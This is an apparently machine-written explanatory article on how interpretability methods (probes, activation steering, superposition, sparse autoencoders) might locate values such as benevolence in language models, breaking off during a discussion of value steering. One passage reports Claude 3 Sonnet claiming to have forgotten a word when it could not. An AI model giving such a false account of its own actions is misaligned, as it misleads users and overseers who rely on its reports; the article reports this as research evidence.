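# Superposition and activation steering as ways of locating values in large language models

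## What it means for a language model to contain a value

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. People ask them for advice about work, money and family, and the advice leans towards certain goals, such as helping others or getting ahead. Psychologists trace such leanings in people to their values. In *Basic Human Values*, Shalom Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance from person to person, and serves as a guiding principle in people's lives.

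Interpretability researchers have begun to look for values in the numbers that a language model computes between a request and its answer. Some break these numbers down into features, which may be in superposition, meaning that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Others use activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the numbers while the model runs and checking whether its answers change. Both methods tend to produce claims such as "the model represents benevolence". Such a claim can mean at least four things, and a study that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

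### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user writes: "My colleague and I did the work together, but the bonus went to me alone. Should I share it or keep it?" Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in the mid-sized models that most of these studies use. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The six open models in *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) have between 28 and 42 layers.

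Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "keep" can reflect who did the work. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it. The numbers the model computes on a particular input are its activations.

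At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token that could come next. Suppose the reply so far is "You should", and only "share" or "keep" can come next. In an invented model with two dimensions, the vector at this point might be (2, −1), where the second number is the score for "share" minus the score for "keep". The score for "keep" is therefore one higher, and the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives it a probability of about 73 percent.

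Most work on values assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions, and that an activation's length along a direction gives the strength of the concept. A property represented this way is called a feature. If benevolence had the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the toy model, the activation (2, −1) would represent it only weakly, with a strength of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4.

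The simplest way to find such a direction is the difference in means, which is the average of the activations on examples that show the value minus the average on examples that do not. The other common tool is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each of ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage. For each value they collected 800 short passages, half of them about the value and half not, and had GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The probe multiplies the activations by a set of weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the output is close to GPT-4o's scores. If a probe does well, the activations carry enough information to recover the label, but the model may not use that information.

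The word "circuit" adds the idea of use, because a circuit is a set of model components that compute a feature from the input and pass it on to affect the output. The smallest components that these studies examine are the neurons of the MLP. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector *x* by its input weights, applies a fixed function σ, and scales its output vector by the result, so it adds σ(*x* · *w*_in) *w*_out to the residual stream. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim et al., 2026) uses this formula to pick out neurons whose output vectors point along the direction of a value. These neurons could be the part of a circuit that writes the value to the residual stream. A full circuit for benevolence in the bonus case would also need the components that register the colleague's loss and those that turn it into a preference for "share".

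### Four senses of "the model represents benevolence"

In the weakest sense, a language model contains a value if it has the concept of that value. When asked what benevolence is, the model can define it well and distinguish it from obedience, but this doesn't imply anything about the bonus.

A model may also recognise the value in a text. For example, when shown the replies "split it with her" and "you earned it", it labels the first as the benevolent one. This is a classification skill, and a model could fully have it even if it always recommends keeping the money.

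Acting out a character is also different from containing a value. A model may recommend sharing when told to answer as a generous person and keeping when told to answer as a ruthless one, so we can't tell from either answer what it would recommend without the instruction.

In the strongest sense, a model contains benevolence if benevolence governs its own choices. When the model has not been assigned a character, its representation of the colleague's welfare affects whether it replies "share" or "keep". A single reply of "share" is poor evidence for this, because a model could recommend sharing just because that is the conventional thing to say. Schwartz notes that benevolence and conformity both promote cooperation, but benevolence does so from an internalised motive and conformity does so to avoid bad outcomes for oneself. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary the case, either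 by making it the custom of the office to keep the bonus or by making the colleague badly in need of the money, and see which change affects the answer.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures some of these gaps with 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offers four actions that express four different values. Four models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time on average when asked which action best fitted a named value. Their accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement) when they were told to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but the drop is small, and the second instruction is simply vaguer, because a person who cares about achievement also cares about other things.

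Ten models released in 2024 and 2025 then chose freely. The correlation between each model's choices and its answers to a standard values questionnaire averaged 0.32, against 0.41 for 47 human participants. Each correlation uses only ten pairs of numbers, one pair per value, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but they give no grounds for inferring a model's choices from how it describes itself. The free choices are also hard to interpret. All ten models made nearly the same choices (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and the human participants' average choices were nearly the same too (0.99). The models and the participants may share a set of values, or some of the options may just have been better advice.

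A model's description of its own values is therefore also distinct from the four senses, and other studies are designed to separate them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has models first mark each value as one to encourage, discourage or leave alone when advising a particular user, and then write the advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compares a model's measured values with how strongly it favours particular actions in a scenario. Those preferences are closer to conduct, but rating the action "share" highly is still different from recommending it.

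The same distinctions arise in studies of activations. Zhang and colleagues split understanding into interpreting a value in the abstract, recognizing it in concrete events, and applying it to decisions. Their probes, trained only on abstract descriptions, also gave higher scores to stories and written reasons for a decision when these matched the value. But the reasons came from text written under a given value, so this result again concerns recognition. Their tests of actual decisions used steering, and the experiment was not designed to show how the models would have chosen without it.

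Han and colleagues come closer to separating a character the model plays from the model's own tendencies. They ran 26,334 queries from real conversations twice, once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a value, and computed a direction for each condition. For the same value, the two directions overlapped only in part. They call a value "intrinsic" if GPT-4o-mini judges that it shows in the wording of an uninstructed answer. An answer can meet this definition even if its recommendation goes against the value, as when it speaks warmly of the colleague but recommends keeping the bonus.

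### Two maps of values from psychology

Most of these studies take their list of values from Schwartz. His theory has ten, each with its own goal, and he arranges them in a circle:

| Value | Goal, in brief |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
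| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is in frequent contact with |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

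Values next to each other in the circle are compatible. For example, an action that serves achievement tends to serve power too. Values on opposite sides conflict. Power and achievement oppose benevolence and universalism, and self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism belongs partly with openness to change and partly with self-interest. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. People differ widely in which values they rank highest, but the pattern of conflicts is much the same.

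The circle appeals to interpretability researchers because they can check its predictions against vectors. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) place twenty values around the circle at equal steps of 18 degrees and use the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity. Neighbouring values should then have a similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart 0, and opposite values −1. The equal spacing goes beyond Schwartz's outline of the theory, where he says only that closer values have more similar motivations. A model could also match the circle merely by learning the concepts from human text, since people write about benevolence and universalism in similar contexts, without any of these values governing what it does.

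The count of twenty comes from later revisions. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides the circle more finely into 19 values and supports the division with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Abootorabi and colleagues adopt a list that adds one more, objectivity. "Benevolence" may therefore mean somewhat different things in a study with ten values and a study with twenty.

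The other borrowed framework is Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed to explain why moralities differ between cultures yet share themes. It holds that moral intuitions rest on several innate psychological systems, or foundations, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. The bonus case illustrates the reason for the split, since equality favours half each and proportionality favours dividing the bonus by contribution. The theory describes how people judge right and wrong, whereas Schwartz's describes what they pursue, and it does not arrange its foundations in a circle of opposing pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues could test only a coarse grouping, with care and equality in one group and the remaining four foundations in the other.

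### Active, dormant, suppressed and absent

A language model can contain a value without showing it in every answer. Schwartz (2022) writes that people's values influence their actions when the values are important to them and relevant in the context, and therefore likely to be activated. A benevolent person is still benevolent while filling in a tax form without thinking of others. Claims about a model's values should allow for this too, and four working terms make that possible.

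| State | Is the representation computed? | Does it affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes, on the inputs at hand | Yes |
| Dormant | Not on the inputs tested, though some ordinary input would make the unmodified model compute it | Yes, on such an input |
| Suppressed | Yes | No, something has cut it off from its former effect |
| Absent | Not by the unmodified model, on any input | No |

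The representation of the colleague's welfare as a reason to share is active if the model computes it when it reads the request and the answer depends on it. It may be dormant if the user asks only how much tax is due on the bonus. Further training to always maximise the user's income may suppress it, so that the model's activations still represent the colleague's loss but its advice no longer depends on it. The representation is absent if no request makes the model compute it, even if the model can define benevolence. These four states apply separately to each sense of having a value. They don't cover every case, since a model might compute something that has never affected its output, and a probe could detect that too.

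The four states differ in how hard they are to establish. One ordinary input that makes the model use the representation is enough to show that it was dormant. Showing suppression requires a comparison to establish that the effect used to exist. No finite set of tests can prove absence, because absence is a claim about every possible input.

Papers often use "latent" for several of these states and for other things. Zhang and colleagues use it for values that a story implies but doesn't name. Abootorabi and colleagues use it for structure in the activations, whether or not the model's choices depend on it. A reader can't tell from either use which of the four states the model is in.

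### When the value comes from outside

Steering causes the most confusion. In the toy model, the vector is (2, −1) and "keep" leads by one. If an experimenter adds (3, 4), which is five units of the benevolence direction, the vector becomes (5, 3) and "share" leads by three. The experimenter might conclude, perhaps too quickly, that they have found the model's benevolence and increased it.

Suppose we instead add (−4, 3), which is just as long but at right angles to the benevolence direction. The vector becomes (−2, 2), and "share" leads by two, so the model recommends sharing. The reading for benevolence is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, the same as before, so the model's representation of benevolence has not changed.

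Something like this may happen in real models. Abootorabi and colleagues compared vectors derived from differences in activations with vectors optimised directly to produce the desired answers. Both kinds shifted the target choices about equally well. The vectors derived from activations matched Schwartz's circle with a rank correlation of up to 0.51, while the optimised vectors showed almost no relation to it. The researchers suspect that the optimised vectors work through shortcuts to the answer.

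Even the first addition, along the benevolence direction, does not show that the unmodified model contains the value. That model might reach a similar state by itself on some other request, in which case the vector has activated a representation the model can already compute, or it might never do so on any input. Later layers process whatever the residual stream contains, regardless of its source, so an added vector can produce generous advice even in a model that never computes the matching representation itself. In the terms above, such a model lacks the value, even if its steered answers look benevolent.

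The first question is whether a value is stored in the model as something that an input or an experimenter can switch on, or whether the model produces generous advice afresh each time from components that serve many other purposes. The second is whether researchers can use any of these methods to distinguish a dormant value from an absent one.

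## How superposition stores more features than a model has dimensions

To have a dormant value, a model must keep a way to represent it even while processing inputs that don't call for it. This would be wasteful if every feature needed its own dimension. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss law, cooking and family quarrels presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition gets around this limit by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, of which there are far more.

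The standard account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on features they had chosen, so that they could see where each network stored each feature. They varied how often the features occurred.

### Small networks with known features

The smallest case has two features, each off (0) or on (1), and a single number *h* to store them in. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store both by setting *h* to the first feature minus the second. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then recovers the first feature from *h* and the second from −*h*. This works unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and *h* is 0.

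*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares the expected squared error of each option. If each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, dropping one feature gives an error of *p* and sharing gives 2*p*². With *p* = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005, so sharing is ten times better. With *p* = 0.6, they are 0.6 and 0.72, so dropping one feature is better. Sharing a dimension works better for rare features because they are seldom on at the same time.

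Elhage and colleagues' networks extend this to *n* features and *d* dimensions. The input *x* lists the strengths of the *n* features. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses *x* to *Wx*, where *W* is a matrix with *d* rows and *n* columns. Column *i*, written *w*_i, is the direction of feature *i*, so *Wx* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The network then computes ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*) as its reconstruction of *x*, where *W*ᵀ is the transpose of *W* and *b* contains one constant, or bias, per feature. Before the ReLU, the readout for feature *i* is

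*x*_i |*w*_i|² + Σ_{j≠i} *x*_j (*w*_i · *w*_j) + *b*_i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

One network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before. When all the features were always active, the network gave a dimension to each of the five most important and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by putting pairs of less important features in opposite directions. A network without the ReLU never stored more than five, because a linear readout can't filter out interference. Each extra feature would have caused at least as much error as it removed.

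In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved a version of this result for a nearly identical network that cubes its readouts instead of applying a ReLU. The error this network can remove grows in proportion to its width *d* when the directions are at right angles, and to *d*³ with superposition, provided the features are rare enough.

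When a model stores five equally important features in two dimensions, and each is active on 5 percent of inputs, training arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, with neighbors 72 degrees apart. The table shows how the overlaps between directions affect the readouts before the bias and the ReLU, for directions of length 1 and active features of strength 1.

| Feature | Angle | Readout if only A is active | Readout if A and C are active |
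|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the negative readouts of C and D, but the 0.31 at B and E remains. A negative bias can remove it. With a bias of −0.45 and a squared length of 1.45 for every direction, A reads 1 and the other four read 0. The correction is exact only when A is at full strength, since at strength 0.5 it reads 0.28. The correction also makes things worse when A and C are active together. B, which is inactive but lies between them, then reads 0.45, and A and C both read 0. This mistake adds little to the network's average error because two or more of the five features are active on only about 2 percent of inputs.

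How often a feature occurs also affects how much room it gets. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more common, the directions of the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network stopped storing it and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposite directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that a feature can also drop out when all features are equally important.

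A rare value could therefore have a direction that is inactive nearly all the time and barely affects the model's performance, or it could have no direction at all. The toy model allows both, and we can't tell from it which to expect in a given case. "Rare" here means rare in the training data, which may have little to do with how often a researcher's test questions touch on the value. People write about generosity constantly, so representing the concept probably helps a language model predict text, whether or not generosity governs the model's own choices.

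All of these results come from networks trained only to reconstruct a list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

### Interference in 4,096 dimensions

Random directions overlap less in high-dimensional spaces than in two dimensions. The cosine between two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√*d*. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

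Suppose 50 features of strength 1 are active at some token, and we read along the direction of another, inactive feature. Each active feature raises or lowers the readout by about 1/64. Because the signs are random, these contributions partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The readout is therefore typically about √50/64 ≈ 0.11 in size, compared with about 1 if that feature were active.

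A threshold of 0.5 separates active features from silent ones well. It is 4.5 times the typical noise, so if the noise follows a normal distribution, only about three silent features in a million will exceed it by chance. A neuron can apply this threshold by adding a bias of −0.5 before a ReLU. But the neuron will also output zero for a stored feature that is active at a strength of only 0.2.

Probe readouts contain the same noise. In this example, a benevolence readout of 0.1 is no evidence that the model is representing benevolence, because a random direction would give a readout of about the same size.

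Steering also adds interference. If we add eight units of one direction, the readout of every other feature shifts by eight times its cosine with that direction. For an unrelated feature the shift is about 0.13, close to the existing noise. For a neighbour with a cosine of 0.4 it is 3.2, three times the neighbour's readout when normally active. If we add 32 units, the typical shift is 0.5, and about one in six inactive features crosses the threshold (ignoring the rescaling that real models apply between layers). When a model gives different advice after we steer it towards benevolence, the change may therefore come from an overlapping feature such as conformity, or from one unrelated to values.

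### How many features fit

This calculation covers typical noise, but an unlucky combination of features can produce much more. If all 50 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 50/64 = 0.78, and the threshold would fail. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, 2026) asked how many dimensions guarantee an accurate readout of every feature, whichever *k* of the *n* features are active.

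Keeping every cosine below ε/*k*, where ε is the permitted error, is enough because the *k* overlaps then add up to less than ε. Random directions meet this condition with high probability if the number of dimensions is proportional to *k*² log *n*. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement works with far fewer dimensions if the readout is linear. An older result shows that a nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activation needs only about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions a linear readout needs, but only about doubles it for the nonlinear method.

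Since *n* appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. But the random construction in the proof needs more than 550,000 dimensions to guarantee an error of at most 0.5 when 50 of a million features are active. A model with 4,096 dimensions could still store a million features if it made occasional errors, as the pentagon network does when A and C are active together.

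The limits on linear readouts matter for research on values because most probes are linear. In the example with two features in one dimension, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 95 percent when each feature is active 5 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score on a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. Sometimes no readout would help. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, their contributions cancel when all three are equally active, so the activation is the same as when none is active.

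Garg and colleagues also distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the activations when the feature is active, from its probe vector, which recovers the feature's strength. To keep interference low, a feature's probe vector has to be nearly at right angles to the representation vectors of the other features, but the representation vectors themselves can overlap a great deal.

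For example, let benevolence have the representation vector (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier toy model, and let conformity have (1, 0). If we read benevolence along its own representation vector, we get 0.6 when only conformity is active. The probe vector (0, 1.25) avoids this error because it gives 1 for benevolence and 0 for conformity, but it is a poor choice for steering. Adding (0, 1.25) to the activations raises benevolence by 1.56 and lowers conformity by 0.94, as measured by the matching conformity probe (1, −0.75). Adding (0.6, 0.8) instead raises benevolence by 1 and leaves conformity unchanged.

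In the most extreme arrangement that Garg and colleagues construct, the vector that represents a feature is nearly at right angles to the vector used to read it, and the representation vectors of all the features are nearly parallel. This is possible only with long vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's two vectors are nearly the same. Nobody knows in advance which situation holds for a value in a real model, so "the benevolence direction" could mean either vector. A probe finds a reading vector, while a difference in means gives a sum of the representation vectors of every feature that is stronger in one set of texts than in the other, which may include features for tone or topic along with the value.

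### Overlap in trained language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use such a dictionary to measure how much superposition a layer contains. They calculate each dictionary feature's share of the total activation over many inputs, take the entropy of these shares, and raise *e* to that power. The result is an effective number of features, which is four when four features have equal shares. Dividing it by the number of neurons gives the number of features per neuron. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it was highest in the early MLPs and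 then declined.

The method measures how much the model uses its features, so it can't count all the features the model stores. If one feature accounts for 97 percent of the activation and three others for 1 percent each, the method counts about 1.2 features. A value that comes up in one request in a thousand would hardly change the result, whether or not the model represents it.

The harm an overlap does also depends on how often and how strongly the two features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures interference by multiplying the overlap of two features by how often they are active together, and then by the average product of their strengths when they are. If active features always have strength 1, two features with a cosine of 0.4 that are both active on one token in 10,000 have an interference of 0.00004. Two features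 with a cosine of only 0.05 that are both active on one token in ten have an interference of 0.005, which is 125 times as much. In sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, the more constrained designs reduced overlap specifically among features that were active together.

If language models arrange their features in a similar way, features that seldom occur together can overlap heavily. Steering may then cause interference that does not occur in the unmodified model, because an experimenter can add a benevolence vector on inputs where the model would not normally compute benevolence.

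*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether overlaps between features affect a model's output. The researchers chose pairs of dictionary features with unrelated descriptions in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and added the direction of one feature to the model's activations as it ran. This moved next-token predictions towards words associated with the other feature, and further when the overlap was larger. The result held after the researchers controlled for the remaining similarity in meaning, though the effects were much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

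A second kind of steering vector, computed from the gradient of a token that strongly activates the first feature, had about ten times the effect, but with these vectors the size of the overlap hardly mattered. Overlap between dictionary directions therefore only partly explains such side effects.

Many of the unrelated pairs, such as locations and data types in programming languages, overlapped in both small models. Gong and colleagues looked for signs of the same overlaps in larger models. They placed short texts that activate one feature in front of a prompt and recorded how often words of the other type entered the model's top 30 predictions. For locations in Llama-3.1-70B, this happened 28.2 percent of the time with texts from strongly overlapping features, compared with 23.1 percent for weakly overlapping features and 24.5 percent for random ones. For numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, weakly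 overlapping features did slightly better than strongly overlapping ones (32.9 against 31.9 percent, with 30.6 percent for random ones), and several other types of feature showed no clear transfer. The evidence that larger models share these overlaps is modest, and it is indirect because it comes from the models' predictions and not from the angles between their features.

The shared overlaps could come from patterns in the training text. Gong and colleagues had two language models look for a plausible association in each of 459,229 shared pairs, and at least one model found an association in only 27.7 percent of them. In a second test, they gave GPT-5-mini a strongly overlapping pair and a weakly overlapping pair, matched for how similar their descriptions were, and asked which pair was more closely related. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3 percent of the time, which suggests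 that some of the overlaps reflect a relation in meaning. If the benevolence vector has the same neighbours in two models, that is therefore weak evidence about their values, because both models may have learned from similar text. A match with Schwartz's circle is weak evidence for the same reason.

### Why finding a direction proves little

The activation spaces of all models of the same width contain the same directions, so even an untrained model's space contains the exact vector that a trained model uses for benevolence, and that vector could be added to the untrained model's activations. Anyone can also take the difference between the mean activations of two sets of texts and name the resulting vector after a value. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear rule can almost always separate 800 activations perfectly, even if they are labeled at random. Success on new texts excludes a chance fit, but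 it shows only that the two kinds of text produce different activations.

We should ask whether the model both writes to the direction and reads from it. A model writes benevolence to a direction if its components add to that direction when someone's welfare is at stake. It reads benevolence from the direction if later components respond to it in a way that affects the answer. Steering tests only whether the model reads from the direction, because the experimenter does the writing. A probe on ordinary inputs provides evidence only about whether the model writes to it.

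We can't answer the question just by looking for weights that connect to the direction, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every neuron's input weights overlap slightly with any direction we choose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this problem "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider it central to going from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing its circuits in general. It is especially serious for dormant values. If no test input makes the model write the value, the only evidence of it is in the weights that would write it, and a researcher has to distinguish these from interference.

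Another way to single out directions is to find the dictionary that describes the activations most compactly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from activations that are sums of at most *K* features, where the features occur in every combination. It proves that any other dictionary with an equally efficient trade-off between its size and the length of its descriptions must sometimes use at least 2*K* features for a single input. This gives a principled reason to prefer some directions over others, although a direction can be part of the best description without affecting the output. The proof also doesn't help locate a feature that never occurs in the sample, such as a dormant value, because that feature adds nothing to the activations used to fit the dictionary.

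Linear probes tend to return sizeable scores on most tokens, which is often hard to square with the simple picture of sparse features. If that picture were right, a probe for benevolence should return only noise on most tokens and a clearly higher score on the few where the feature is active. If the noise is 0.11, as in the calculation above, and the probe returns 0.4 throughout a page of tax rules, random interference is an unlikely explanation.

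The probe may respond to several features at once, such as concern for others, a polite tone and the giving of advice, so that at least one is usually active. In that case, a moderate score is poor evidence of benevolence. Alternatively, a benevolence feature may be active at a low level throughout the text, in which case a threshold of 0.5 would remove a real signal. Benevolence may also not correspond to a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite findings that some concepts in language models take up several dimensions and that some quantities vary along curves. An experimenter could begin to separate these cases by rewriting the text so that it keeps its tone and advice but no longer involves anyone's welfare, then checking whether the score falls.

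## Searching for value features with sparse autoencoders

A researcher who trains a probe chooses a label and then fits a direction to it, so that direction may mix several features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. If a model has a feature for benevolence that is distinct from politeness, an SAE might learn a separate direction for it. An SAE might also find features that nobody had thought to test for.

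### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE is a separate network trained on a language model's activations, while the language model stays the same. For each dictionary feature, the encoder multiplies the activation by a set of weights, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The resulting strengths, nearly all zero, are the sparse code. The decoder has a direction for each feature, which it multiplies by the feature's strength, and it adds up the results to reconstruct the activation.

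Suppose a dictionary has three entries in two dimensions: benevolence with the direction (0.6, 0.8), conformity with (1, 0) and tax with (−1, 0). Their encoder weights are (0, 1.25), (1, −0.75) and (−1, 0), with no biases. For the activation (2.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 2, 1 and −2.2, then sets the negative value to zero, so the code is 2, 1 and 0. The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1 × (1, 0), which gives the original activation, (2.2, 1.6). In the terms of Garg and colleagues, the encoder learns a probe vector for each feature and the decoder learns a representation vector.

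In the version that Anthropic used in 2024, training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ_i *f*_i |*d*_i|,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction of the activation *x*, *f*_i is the strength of entry *i* and *d*_i is its direction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. The penalty includes the length of *d*_i because the SAE could otherwise escape it with small strengths and long directions. In the example above, the error is zero and the penalty is 3λ. Some newer designs have no penalty. TopK, for instance, simply keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries at each token.

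This objective favours short, accurate descriptions of the activations, without reference to concepts or to what the language model does next. Researchers therefore label the entries and test the labels in separate steps. To label an entry, they collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or another language model describes what these texts have in common. To test the label, they fix the entry's strength at a chosen value while the model runs, which is called clamping, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

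### Claude 3 Sonnet and its successors

It was unclear whether this would work on a large model until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped this entry to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

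In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. It claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't forget on request. Clamping an entry for openness and honesty produced an accurate answer. Clamping an entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas also led the model to reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Because two entries with quite different labels had much the same effect, an honest answer after steering doesn't establish that a representation of honesty caused it.

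The same paper uses ablation, a more informative test. The researchers gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set active entries to zero, one at a time, to find which ones made it favour "sad" over "happy". The two that mattered most were entries for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The model had computed both by itself, and removing them changed its prediction, so both were active in the sense this reference uses. Some of the entries with the highest activation, such as one for the word "alone", were less informative about how the model made its prediction.

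An equivalent test for the bonus case would take an unsteered model that recommends sharing, set its benevolence entry to zero and check whether "share" becomes less likely. Templeton and colleagues listed the features that activate when people ask about Claude's goals and values as a topic for later work. They also warned readers not to infer much from the existence of a feature for lying, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

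Two years later, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the results on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs of about 32,000 entries per layer. The basic method worked. An entry for coffee in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when they clamped it to a higher value, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

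Other entries did not match their labels. An entry in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead. A supposed Morocco entry also responded to "morsel" and "morals". An entry for climate change was active on 97 percent of tokens. Steering could also have unintended effects. A mild push on a tennis entry changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only when the researchers doubled the push.

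Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and say that they are not representative, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels are wrong. But the coffin case shows how a steering test can seem to confirm a bad label. Anyone who had tried only prompts about drinks would have concluded that the entry stood for coffee. An entry labeled "benevolence" needs tests on texts that express benevolence without using the word, and on texts that use similar words for something else.

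### Splitting, absorption and instability

Even if every label were correct, a concept could have more than one entry. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco entry in their smallest SAE, two in a larger one and eleven more specific ones in a still larger one. Similarly, a small dictionary might have one entry for benevolence, while a larger one has separate entries for generosity to friends, care for children and kindness to strangers. Both dictionaries would describe the same activations, so we cannot count the model's values by counting entries.

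The resulting entries are also not always easy to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues found five entries in one layer with labels about coffee, and wrote ten terms to fit each label. The matching entry was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms.

A more serious problem for research on values is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues have described and which results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents benevolence as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the text is about a parent caring for a child, so the activation for such a text is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the childcare entry instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation without the benevolence entry at a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder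 toward this second dictionary.

The sparser solution requires the benevolence entry to be inactive on texts about childcare. Encoder weights of (1, −1) achieve this because they give 0 for those texts and 1 for other benevolent texts. A researcher who reads only the benevolence entry would conclude that the model does not represent benevolence when a parent looks after a child, even though the model's activation on such a text contains the full benevolence direction. An inactive entry is therefore poor evidence that a value is absent from the model's activation on a particular input.

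Templeton and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. They could check how often a concept was present when its entry was active, but found it much harder to measure how often the entry was active when the concept was present. An inactive entry is evidence that the concept is absent only if this second rate is high.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs learn different features from one training run to the next, even on the same data. A feature for benevolence in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another.

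### Steering values with dictionary features

The main attempt to steer values through an SAE is *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* by Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They used two small instruct models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, and public SAEs for one layer of each. They selected the 25 features that were most active on the words "your values" in an instruction to answer according to one's values, rather than choosing features by their labels. They then boosted one feature at a time to 100 times its strength, at those words only.

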